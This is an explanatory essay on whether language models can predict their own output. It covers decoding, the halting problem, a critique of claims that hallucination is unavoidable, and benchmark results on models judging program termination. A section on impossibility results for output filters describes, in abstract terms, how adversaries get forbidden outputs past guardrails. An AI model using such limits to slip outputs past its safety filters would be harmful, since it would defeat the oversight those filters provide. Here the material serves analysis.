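# Can a language model predict its own output before generating it? The halting problem and the limits of self-prediction

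## How a language model writes, stops and can be predicted

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by running such a program over and over, adding one piece of text each time. Whether a model can predict its own reply before producing it is partly a practical question. Companies that run these models want to know how long a reply will be, because short requests otherwise get stuck behind long ones. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this problem. The question also matters to safety researchers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) want to find out whether a model has committed to a course of action before it responds or changes course as it writes.

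Some authors argue that the undecidability of the halting problem, a result about computers in general, rules out this kind of prediction. To judge that argument, we need to be fairly exact about what the model computes, what makes it stop, and what there is to predict.

### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and the rest are fragments or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Generation begins with a prompt, the text that the user and the operator supply. The software splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through the network once, which is called a forward pass. Each token has a list of numbers, its hidden state, which the network revises at every layer using information from earlier tokens. Small models have a dozen layers, and the largest have more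 than a hundred.

By the last layer, the hidden state of the final token serves as a summary of the whole text so far. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its size at roughly a thousand to ten thousand numbers. The network compares this summary with a stored list of the same size for each token v in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. That gives a score z(v) for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

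p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

The forward pass ends with a set of probabilities for the next token, and choosing from them is a separate step. For this reason, Aboulalaâ warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word". The surrounding software chooses a token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen in all the earlier ones.

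The loop ends when the software picks an end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence". This token is part of the vocabulary, and the network has no separate mechanism for stopping. As Barolo explains, developers attach the token to the end of every training text, so the network learns to give it a high probability where a text looks complete.

Operators can also cut a reply short. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, which documents its Claude models for software developers, distinguishes replies that end naturally from those that reach a maximum length set by the developer and those that produce a phrase the developer chose as a stop signal. Replies also stop when they fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, or when the model requests a tool, such as a web search, whose result is added to the text before the model resumes writing.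 The size limits are now large, and for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

A reply that hits a limit stops only because someone set that limit. Merzouk and colleagues discarded every reply that reached their cutoff, and Wen and colleagues discarded those longer than 2,048 tokens, so both sets of results on length describe only replies that ended on their own.

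### A model with three tokens

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a made-up model whose vocabulary is just "very", "good" and the end token. A user asks it for an opinion of a film. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the last token it wrote, whereas a real model's depend on everything in its context window.

| Text so far | "very" | "good" | end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the prompt | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
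| ends in "very" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ends in "good" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

To find the probability of a complete reply, multiply the probabilities of its tokens in order and then multiply by the probability of the end token. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, write this as

p(y) = p(EOS | y) × p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}),

where y is the reply, T is its length, and the bar means "given the text so far". They note that many authors leave out the end token, which is a mistake. The reply "good" has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The reply "very good" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Without the last factor the second product would be 0.30, but that is the chance that a reply *begins* with "very good", and longer replies do that as well.

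The table also allows an empty reply, with probability 0.1. Real models occasionally produce these too. For example, Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content, typically just after a tool returns its result, and Anthropic classes this as a natural ending.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

How predictable the output is depends heavily on how the software chooses each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one, so the prompt determines the output. The toy model then produces "very" (0.5), "good" (0.6) and the end token (0.8) every time. These probabilities multiply to 0.24, which is lower than the 0.32 probability of the reply "good". Greedy decoding can miss the most probable reply because it considers only the next token, and the most probable reply may not start with the most probable token.

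Under sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. The prompt now determines only how probable each reply is. Over many runs, the toy model would reply "good" about 32 times in 100, "very good" about 24 times, and something else about 44 times. A setting called the temperature controls the randomness. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Temperatures below 1 favour the most probable tokens, while those above 1 make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy model's opening probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

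Uncertainty at each step compounds quickly. If the leading token had probability 0.45, the figure Aboulalaâ uses, at every step, the chance that sampling would follow the greedy path for seven tokens would be 0.45⁷, or about 0.004. For a hundred tokens it would be below one in 10³⁴. Reply lengths also vary between runs, but far less. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answer each of a set of school mathematics problems ten times. On average, a reply's length differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine.

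In theory, the prompt fixes the output under greedy decoding, but on real servers the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to say something about the physicist Richard Feynman, gave 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

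The replies differed because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many other users' requests the server was handling at that moment. When Thinking Machines rewrote the software to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the software ran somewhat slower. The variation came from the software running the model, so someone who knew only the model and the prompt would not have predicted it.

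Users cannot always choose greedy decoding. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, must be run at a temperature of 1.0 when rented through Amazon, according to AWS's documentation, *Claude Fable 5*. Results that hold only for greedy decoding therefore may not apply to the replies people receive from such a model.

### Four things one might predict

"Predicting the output" can mean at least four things: whether the model will stop, how long the output will be, what its exact words will be, or whether it will have some property, such as a particular final answer or a refusal. The toy model shows how far apart these are. (Length here counts words and leaves out the end token.)

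| Target | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop? | yes | yes, with probability 1 |
| How long is it? | two words | most often one word (probability 0.37) |
| Which exact words? | "very good" | best guess "good" (0.32) |
| Does it contain "good"? | yes | yes, with probability 0.83 |

Under greedy decoding, a single run settles all four. Under sampling, even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the model will be wrong about the exact words at least about two times in three, but the same forecaster can predict that the reply contains "good" and be right five times in six. The gap is much wider for real replies of several hundred tokens, since ten solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in nearly every sentence and still arrive at the same number.

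Knowing the exact words would also reveal the other three targets, but knowing those targets would not necessarily reveal the exact words. An argument that nobody can predict a model's wording therefore does not show that nobody can predict its answer. Some prompts link the targets more closely. In one test by Merzouk and colleagues, the prompt told the model to count down from a given number, which leaves a model that complies little freedom in wording or length.

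### Who or what does the predicting

The most direct way to get a prediction is to ask the model, for example, how many words its reply will have or what its answer will be. The model's response is its self-prediction. The same loop produces this prediction token by token, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other output.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small predictor that estimates a quantity from the model's hidden states rather than its words. They run the model on many prompts, save the hidden states, record how each reply turned out, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the states, and test it on new prompts. The simplest kind of probe is linear, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A weighted sum can do very little computing, so Merzouk and colleagues take its success as a sign that the information was already present in the state. This inference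 is reasonable, but it does not show whether the network uses the information or whether the model could state it if asked.

An outside observer has no access to the hidden states. The observer might be a person who has read many of the model's replies, or a second model that has learned from examples which prompts lead to long replies. Observers provide a baseline for judging the model's forecasts of its own output. If an observer who sees only the prompt forecasts as well as the model does, the model's forecast is no evidence that it has special knowledge about itself.

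Wen and colleagues used all of these methods to predict the length of a reply before its first token. On one collection of chat conversations, the replies of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 356 tokens. The model's own stated estimates missed by 283 tokens on average. BERT, an older language model that read only the prompt, missed by 133, and a small neural-network probe on the hidden states missed by 85. The hidden states therefore held a good deal of information about length that the stated estimates did not reflect. The probe and BERT had both trained on thousands of examples of the right answer, whereas the model simply had to name a number, so these results do not show that the model is the worst judge of its own replies.

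### What "before generating" means

Any predictor that depends on the model needs some computation to happen first. Wen and colleagues distinguish static prediction, made after the network has processed the prompt but before it has produced any output, from dynamic prediction, which they update as the reply grows. Static prediction is the stricter test and the natural reading of "before generating". When a static prediction is made, the network has completed a forward pass over the prompt, which fixes the probabilities of the first token, but it has not yet run the hundreds of passes that will produce the rest.

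Reasoning models complicate this. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and users may see only part of it or none. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists this thinking as always on. If asked to predict its answer to a hard arithmetic problem, such a model can solve the problem in its draft and report the result as a forecast. The forecast comes before the visible reply and may well be correct, but the model has already done the computation it was supposed to predict. An experiment that does not control for the draft cannot distinguish a real forecast from a copied answer. A stated forecast comes "before" the output in the strict sense only if it makes up the first tokens the model writes, with no reasoning ahead of it.

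Three obstacles could limit a predictor: undecidability, the amount of computation required, and chance. Some classes of questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single method answers every case correctly. Even when a method exists, it may take as much computation as producing the output itself. Chance comes from sampling, which uses random draws that don't depend on the model or the prompt. Greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic removes chance but not the other two obstacles, so it is the clearest setting for examining the argument from the halting problem.

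## The halting problem and the claim that a model cannot know what it will say

The halting problem is to decide, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm solves it. The full proof follows, because the dispute about language models depends on its details.

### The proof

A program is text, so a program can take another program's text, or even its own, as input. Suppose someone has written a perfect halting predictor, H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes and correctly returns whether p "stops" or "runs forever" on x.

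With H in hand, we can write a contrary program, D. Its input is the text of some program p, and it works as follows:

1. D runs H to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input.
2. If H returns "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs forever", D stops at once.

When D runs on its own text, H must predict the outcome of that same run. If H returns "stops", D loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such H can exist. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the proof in essentially this form in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*

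The argument can seem like a trick, so it helps to apply it to a predictor that someone could build. Suppose H runs p for a million steps, then returns "stops" if p has finished and "runs forever" if it has not. When D receives its own text, it begins by running H, which takes at least a million steps, so D cannot finish within its first million. H therefore returns "runs forever", and D then stops. A programmer could raise the limit enough for H to predict this D correctly, but the same construction would produce another program that the new predictor gets wrong.

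Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears there. Turing designed machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will print digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. In 1952, Stephen Kleene published a self-referential proof about stopping, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem" to the literature. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because the printing problem converts easily into the halting problem. For a language model, the two problems are nearly the same, because a reply that ends naturally ends when the model emits one particular symbol, the end token.

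### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program and every input. For any one program with one input, though, some algorithm does give the right answer. The program either stops or runs forever, so either an algorithm that always returns "stops" or one that always returns "runs forever" is right, even if nobody knows which.

For some programs, nobody yet knows whether they stop. One example is a program that checks one number after another for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops if it finds one. Proving or refuting the conjecture would settle whether the program stops, and the halting theorem does not prevent anyone from doing so. In many other cases it is easy to tell, such as when a program has no loops or other repetition and so must stop, or when its only instruction is to repeat itself. If a program does stop,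 running it and waiting will eventually show this. But no general method works for the programs that never stop, and waiting does not help with these because someone who has waited a year cannot tell whether the program would have finished the next day.

For every predictor, there is a program that it gets wrong, but it does not follow that every predictor gets the same program wrong. In the million-step example, the predictor inside D gets D wrong, but one that runs D for more steps gets it right.

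The theorem applies to outside observers as much as to a program examining itself, since H and D are different programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, connects the proof to an old argument against perfect introspection: if you could find out what you were going to do in ten seconds, you could then do something else. But that argument works only if the person receives the forecast in time to defy it. Most programs never receive forecasts of their own behaviour, and some predict themselves correctly.

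### The argument about language models

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, apply the theorem to language models. They want to show that nobody can ever eliminate hallucinations, the false or unfounded statements that models present as fact. The claim that a model cannot predict its own output is a step towards this conclusion. Their argument runs in this order:

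1. Halting is undecidable for language models, so a model does not know how long its output will be.
2. The model therefore cannot know exactly what it will generate.
3. Because it cannot check its output in advance, it "can generate anything at all".
4. It can therefore generate hallucinations.

Before making their argument, Banerjee and colleagues explain undecidability as meaning that an algorithm cannot predict its own behaviour. This explanation already contains much of their conclusion. The theorem shows that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of all programs, but they treat it as showing that no program can predict anything about its own behaviour.

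### Is halting undecidable for language models?

Banerjee and colleagues offer two proofs. In the shorter one, they classify language models as a kind of Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has an unlimited tape for memory. Since no program can decide whether Turing machines halt, they reason that no program can decide whether language models do.

The halting problem is undecidable for Turing machines in general, but it does not follow that it is undecidable for language models, because a problem can be undecidable for a large class and easy for a smaller class inside it. For example, a Turing machine can carry out any program without loops, and every such program halts. The same is true of programs with a built-in counter that shuts them down after a thousand steps. To prove that halting is undecidable for language models, one has to show that they include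 enough of the difficult cases.

Banerjee and colleagues anticipate the objection and try to meet it in their longer proof. They assume that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input. They then argue that if an algorithm could decide whether any given language model halts, it could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts on a given input. A language model could be set up to imitate the Turing machine step by step, so the answer for the model would also be the answer for the machine. But no algorithm can decide halting for all Turing machines, so none can decide it for all language models.

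The argument is a valid reduction, the usual way of proving that a new problem is undecidable. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that a language model can simulate every Turing machine, for which Banerjee and colleagues cite D. Schuurmans's *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. As its title indicates, that paper is about models with an added external memory. A model whose memory can grow without limit differs from a transformer with a fixed context window, and whether a real transformer can simulate every Turing machine depends on what one assumes about its memory and arithmetic. The longer proof therefore applies to certain augmented systems, but Banerjee and colleagues conclude that halting is "certainly undecidable" for language models, at least those based on transformers.

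### From "not always" to "never"

Even if we grant the longer proof, it shows only that a language model cannot *always* predict how many tokens it will generate. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a model "can never predict" this, which does not follow from the result that no algorithm decides halting in all cases.

Suppose a model under greedy decoding, when told to reply with the single word "yes", always outputs that word and then the end token. A prediction that this reply will be one word long is correct, even if nobody can work out how long the model's computations will run on some other prompts.

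A forecast can also be useful without being exact. The estimates of reply length from Wen and colleagues' probe were often some way off, but they contained information about a quantity that should be unknowable in advance if the stronger reading of the argument is right.

### Unknown length and unknown content

It is trivially true that someone who does not know an output's length does not know exactly what it will be, because the exact words include the point at which they end. But this is not enough to support Banerjee and colleagues' further conclusion that a model has no way of checking its output for errors in advance, because such a check depends on the output's content.

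Suppose a system receives the text of a program, writes "42", and then adds one dot for every step the program takes, emitting the end token when the program stops. No method can predict the length of its output for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem. But we do know that the output is 42 followed only by dots, which make no false statement. If 42 is the right answer to the user's question, we can certify the output as correct without knowing when it will end.

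The length of a reply can also be known when its content is not. If a model must reply with either "heads" or "tails", and the software picks one at random with equal probability, the reply will be one word long, but nobody can say in advance which word it will be.

Banerjee and colleagues also give a direct proof that predicting the content of a model's output is impossible. They suppose that a predictor, PA, takes a language model L and an input I, returns the output and accepts if the output is finite, and rejects if it is infinite. They then define an algorithm X, which takes a language model L and runs PA on two copies of it, so that PA predicts what L does with itself as input. X loops forever if PA accepts and halts if PA rejects. When X receives itself as input, PA is therefore wrong whichever result it gives. They conclude that PA cannot exist and that language models cannot predict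 what they will generate.

This is the halting proof with PA in place of H and X in place of D. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo use the same pattern, including the name X and the two copies of the input, to prove the ordinary theorem about programs in general. The argument works there because the hypothetical predictor must handle every program, and X is a program.

PA, by contrast, only has to handle language models, and Banerjee and colleagues do not show that X is one. X is a short routine that copies its input, calls a predictor and branches on the result. It has no vocabulary, assigns no probabilities and chooses no tokens. The proof lists a language model among its assumptions but never uses it. If X is not a language model, PA can be wrong about X without contradicting the assumption that it handles language models.

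One could repair the proof by building a language model that behaves exactly as X does. The model would have to be able to run any program, including PA, so the repair relies on the same assumption about universal simulation as the longer halting proof. The repaired proof would still show that no predictor is right about all such models on all inputs. It would not show a limit specific to self-knowledge, because PA is a separate program that an outside observer could equally well use.

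The repaired example would also be an unusual language model, because all it does is compute a forecast of its own behaviour and then do the opposite. An ordinary model answering a question about French history is not given a forecast of its answer to contradict.

### Can a model "generate anything"?

A model can generate text, and its output can be predicted, without comparing all possible outputs. Banerjee and colleagues, in support of the claim that a model can generate anything, argue that it could predict its output only by considering every possible output and picking the most probable. They conclude that it cannot do this because there are infinitely many outputs, including endless ones. But greedy decoding never makes this comparison, and anyone can predict its output by carrying out the same steps in advance. This may take a lot of computation, but the amount is finite for any reply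 that ends.

Unpredictability also does not imply that anything is possible. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair six-sided die, but it never comes up seven. The system that writes "42" and a row of dots produces output of unpredictable length, but it never writes "43". Under greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, each prompt has exactly one possible output, even if nobody has worked out what it is.

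*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) presents impossibility results for filters that check a model's output. The most general of these results assumes that the model can produce every finite string of symbols. The paper notes that the ability to run any program does not by itself establish this assumption, and that anyone who relies on it has to justify it for the case at hand.

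A better argument for something close to what Banerjee and colleagues want does not involve halting. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling any finite reply could in principle follow any prompt. This conclusion depends on the sampling method, and many systems discard the least probable tokens before drawing, which rules out a great many replies. The conclusion is also compatible with excellent forecasts, since a forecaster can give a reply a one-in-a-trillion chance without ruling it out and still know a good deal about what the model will do.

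As a final demonstration, Banerjee and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write a random five-word sentence and to announce, five words before the end of the answer, that five words were left. The models also had to make a similar announcement ten words before the end, and to keep adding announcements until no more would fit. On their reading of the task, another always fits, because each announcement is five words long and leaves room for one more before it, so the correct answer would be infinitely long. No model gave that answer, and they take this as confirming every step of their argument.

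It is hard to see how. By their own account, no finite reply is correct, so even a model that knew exactly what it would output would fail. A task with a finite solution would be more informative. For example, one could ask for a paragraph that states at some point that exactly twenty words remain, then count the words that follow.

### The version that survives

The halting problem does limit what can be predicted about a language model that uses greedy decoding, can read from and write to an unlimited external memory, and carries out any program in its prompt without error. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every prompt, whether this system's reply will end. This holds even for a single fixed model. Hamkins and Nenu explain that a universal machine can run any program it receives as input, so a method that predicted halting for that one machine on all inputs would predict halting for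 all programs.

The same limit applies to a reply's length and exact words, which in the worst case are as impossible to predict as whether the reply stops. Anyone who could always work out the length, or establish that the reply never ended, could also decide whether it stopped. Anyone who knew that a reply would stop could run the system to the end and read off its length and wording.

Some properties of the output are also undecidable. Suppose we instruct the system to run a program in its external memory and to write "yes" only if the program stops. Predicting whether "yes" will appear then requires predicting whether the program stops. Other properties are decidable, such as whether the first token is "The", which a single forward pass determines.

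Any predictor for such a system must also fail on infinitely many prompts, either by answering wrongly or by never answering. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the right answers for those prompts and get a perfect predictor, which the theorem shows is impossible. These limits apply equally to the model, its developers and everyone else, so they give no reason to think that a model knows less about its coming output than an observer does.

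The result does not apply directly to real models, because they have finite memory and operators cap the length of their replies. People who repeat the claim tend to leave out these qualifications. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang et al., 2025), a long survey of research on hallucination, states that the halting problem for language models "has been shown" to be undecidable, and that a model therefore cannot predict how many tokens it will generate, but gives no conditions on memory. It later makes the stronger claim that models cannot determine in advance when they should stop, and lists this among the causes of logical errors in long outputs.

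To stop at the right place, the network only has to detect when the text is finished. It does not have to predict where the end will be, just as a person can end a story at the right place without knowing beforehand how many words it will take.

### Infinitely many errors, and rare ones

The surviving result guarantees that every predictor of an idealised system fails on infinitely many prompts. These failures could be rare in practice, because a set of prompts can be infinite and still almost never come up.

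In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument in direct reply to Banerjee and colleagues, among others. One of their theorems supports the pessimists: there is a way of assigning correct answers to questions such that every language model, whatever its design and training, answers infinitely many questions wrongly. Another theorem, which is compatible with the first, shows that a suitable training method, given enough training examples with correct answers, can push the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero.

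For example, suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, choosing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A predictor that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many numbers, but the chance of picking one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

In their proof, Suzuki and colleagues use a deliberately crude training method that memorises the answers to the questions in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. There are only finitely many questions up to any given length, and questions beyond some length are rare, so with enough data the method will have seen almost every question people are likely to ask. The proof holds even if no algorithm could work out the answers.

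It therefore also applies to forecasting. Suppose the question is how long a given model's reply to a given prompt will be under greedy decoding, with "it never ends" as a permitted answer. A separate program that had memorised enough correct examples could answer with as small an error rate as we like, even though the problem as a whole is undecidable.

The theorem has limited practical value, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data it requires can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The examples must also have the same distribution as the later questions, and their answers must be right. This is difficult for halting, because someone would have to supply the answer "it never ends" for the relevant prompts, and no amount of running the model will reveal it. The theorem does show that a predictor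 need not be wrong often just because a problem is undecidable. Suzuki and colleagues argue that if a predictor often fails, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than the halting theorem.

Amer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about filters. They prove that if a model can produce every string, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter misclassifies infinitely many outputs. They explain that this puts no lower bound on the average error, because however a model's outputs are distributed, some finite collection of them accounts for, say, 99.9% of what it produces. A filter can pass the permitted outputs in that collection and block everything else. It never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than once in a thousand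 times.

Such a filter exists for every finite collection of outputs, but no single algorithm can construct one for each collection, since that algorithm could be used to decide the undecidable question one output at a time. The same reasoning applies to a finite list of prompts with the correct forecast next to each.

Good average performance is less reassuring when someone chooses difficult cases on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss for filters. If an adversary makes a fraction α of all requests and gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one request in a hundred comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least $1,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per request, even if the filter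 almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users. An adversary could attack length forecasts in a similar way, tying up a company's servers by searching for prompts whose replies run far longer than predicted.

### How well models judge whether programs stop

These arguments show that accurate prediction is possible in principle, but leave open whether anyone can achieve it on cases that matter. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by testing five language models on a version of the halting problem. The models had to decide whether each of 2,328 C programs would stop on every possible input, which is harder than deciding whether it stops on one. The programs came from the 2025 edition of an international competition for software verification tools, which try to prove facts about other programs. About 66% of the programs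 always stop, and their median length was about 6,000 tokens.

A model could answer that a program always stops, that it can run forever, or that the answer is unknown. If it answered that a program can run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the program, and a separate tool checked this description. The competition's scoring is severe:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly answers that the program always stops | +2 |
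| Correctly answers that it can run forever, with a valid description | +1 |
| Correctly answers that it can run forever, without a valid description | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly answers that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly answers that it always stops | −32 |

One wrong "always stops" answer cancels sixteen correct ones. If every program had equal weight (the official formula weights categories of program equally), a model that answered "always stops" every time would be right about two thirds of the programs and score roughly −22,600 points. A perfect set of answers would score about 3,850.

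Sultan and colleagues generated twenty answers per program. In the main version of the test, they drew ten and accepted a verdict only if all the definite answers among them agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". The table gives the scores under this rule, along with F1 scores for single answers. An F1 score combines how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.

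| Model | Score with agreement rule | F1, always stops | F1, can run forever | Valid descriptions among correct "can run forever" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 41% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. GPT-4o, an older model that does not write out reasoning before it answers, did far worse. The comparison with the tools is approximate because the models did not enter the competition officially and used different, generally more expensive computing resources.

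The agreement rule greatly improved the weaker models' scores. With single answers, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. The halting theorem rules out a predictor that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that is reliable when it does answer, so declining to answer is a legitimate response to undecidability. GPT-5 declined on only 3% of programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8%, compared with 22% to 30% for the other three models.

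Even the best models backed up only about two in five of their correct "can run forever" answers with a description that the checking tool accepted, as the last column of the table shows. Most of the rejected descriptions had the right format but the wrong content. Because the models often could not prove their correct answers, a user who needs a guarantee gets much less from them than the F1 scores suggest.

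The competition's complicated format may be part of the trouble. Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, in which the model states a condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition for 87% of 40 short programs, and for 77% of another 40 whose conditions involved products and squares.

Sultan and colleagues think it unlikely that the models had memorised a public collection of programs. Renaming functions and variables made no difference to the results, and the models also did well with the simpler format, which was new. However, performance got worse as programs grew longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads of instructions at once.

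Sultan and colleagues note that the competition's programs came from contributions by the research community and were not designed to defeat the predictor. A contrary program like D would have to contain the model that was judging it, and none of these programs did. The results are therefore consistent with the halting theorem, and they are good evidence that undecidability does not prevent accurate judgements about the programs people actually write. They are weaker evidence about self-prediction, because the models could read each program in full and reason about it before answering, whereas a model asked about its own next reply has no copy of its own program to read.

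## What finite memory changes, and what prediction costs

The halting theorem applies to machines whose memory can grow without limit. A language model with a fixed context window has finite memory, so if it uses greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, an algorithm can always tell whether its reply will end. In the worst case the algorithm is far too slow to use, so the practical question is how much computation a prediction takes.

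### A finite system stops or repeats

Suppose a model has a sliding window of 1,000 tokens, so each new token depends only on the last 1,000 tokens of text. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever a new one is added. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full window has at most 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. If the model writes 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ more tokens after the window fills, at least one of these contents must occur twice. Under greedy decoding, the same contents always lead to the same next token and therefore the same next window, so the model repeats the same cycle forever.

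A small change to the toy model from the first section shows this. Suppose "very" became the most probable token after "very". Greedy decoding would then produce "very very very" without end. Each token in that model depends only on the one before it, so we can tell from the second "very" that the reply will never stop.

This lets us test whether a reply will halt by running the model and recording the window's contents at every step. Eventually, either the end token appears and the reply stops, or the same contents appear a second time, which means the reply will never stop. The list of contents could become enormous, but we can avoid keeping it by running two copies of the model on the same prompt, with one writing two tokens for every token the other writes. If the output cycles, the faster copy's window will eventually match the slower one's.

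The halting proof does not refute this test, because the contrary program D would have to fit the whole test, along with its own instructions, into the memory of the systems being tested. The test compares two windows, so a model with a 1,000-token window has no room to run it on itself, but an outside observer with a little more than twice the model's memory does.

The guarantee has little practical value when the cycle is long. A computer that had written a trillion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10³⁰ by now. Even a model with a small window could, in principle, run far longer than that by using 900 tokens of its window as a counter, one digit per token, and stopping only after it had gone through all 10⁹⁰⁰ values.

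### What the argument assumes

The argument needs a deterministic system. If rounding varies with the load on the server, or if the software samples at random, the same window can lead to different tokens, so a repeated window no longer proves that the output will loop. But software usually draws its random numbers from a generator that is a deterministic program with finite memory. Someone who knows the generator's internal state can compare it along with the window, and the argument works again.

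It also assumes that the network does not receive an ever-growing position number, because a system with an endless counter never returns to exactly the same state. A network that uses only the distances between tokens in the window avoids this problem.

A less obvious assumption is that the text in the window determines the next token. To avoid repeating work, software commonly stores numbers that the network computed for earlier tokens and reuses them at every pass. When the oldest token drops out, the stored numbers for the remaining tokens don't change, even though the network computed some of them while the dropped token was still in the window. They can therefore carry information from dropped text, so two identical windows may lead to different next tokens.

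Treating the stored numbers as part of the system's state solves this problem. These numbers have limited digits, so there are still finitely many possible states and the model still either stops or cycles, but the cycle can be longer. If each layer looks back over 1,000 positions in the layer below, a 32-layer network can carry information across about 32,000 tokens. The limit on the number of states then rises from 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ to about 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰.

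A hard length limit makes all of this unnecessary. If the operator cuts off every reply at 128,000 tokens, the maximum Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.1, every reply stops, and anyone can predict this without examining the model. The same is true if the software ends the reply when the context window is full. It may still be unclear whether the model will emit the end token before reaching the limit, but 128,000 forward passes are always enough to find out.

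### Window length as memory

Many papers describe transformers as Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. This is consistent with the cycle argument because the proofs allow some part of the model to grow with its input. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fix the number of parameters and the precision of the arithmetic, let only the context window grow with the input length n, and show exactly how much growth is necessary.

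They write WINDOW[s(n)] for the yes-or-no problems that such a model can solve with a window of about s(n) tokens and a chain of thought of any length. SPACE[s(n)] stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve using about s(n) cells of its tape. As long as s(n) is at least n and never decreases, they prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

A Turing machine can do whatever the model does. It keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, computes the next one, appends it, erases the oldest, and reuses the same scratch space for the next token.

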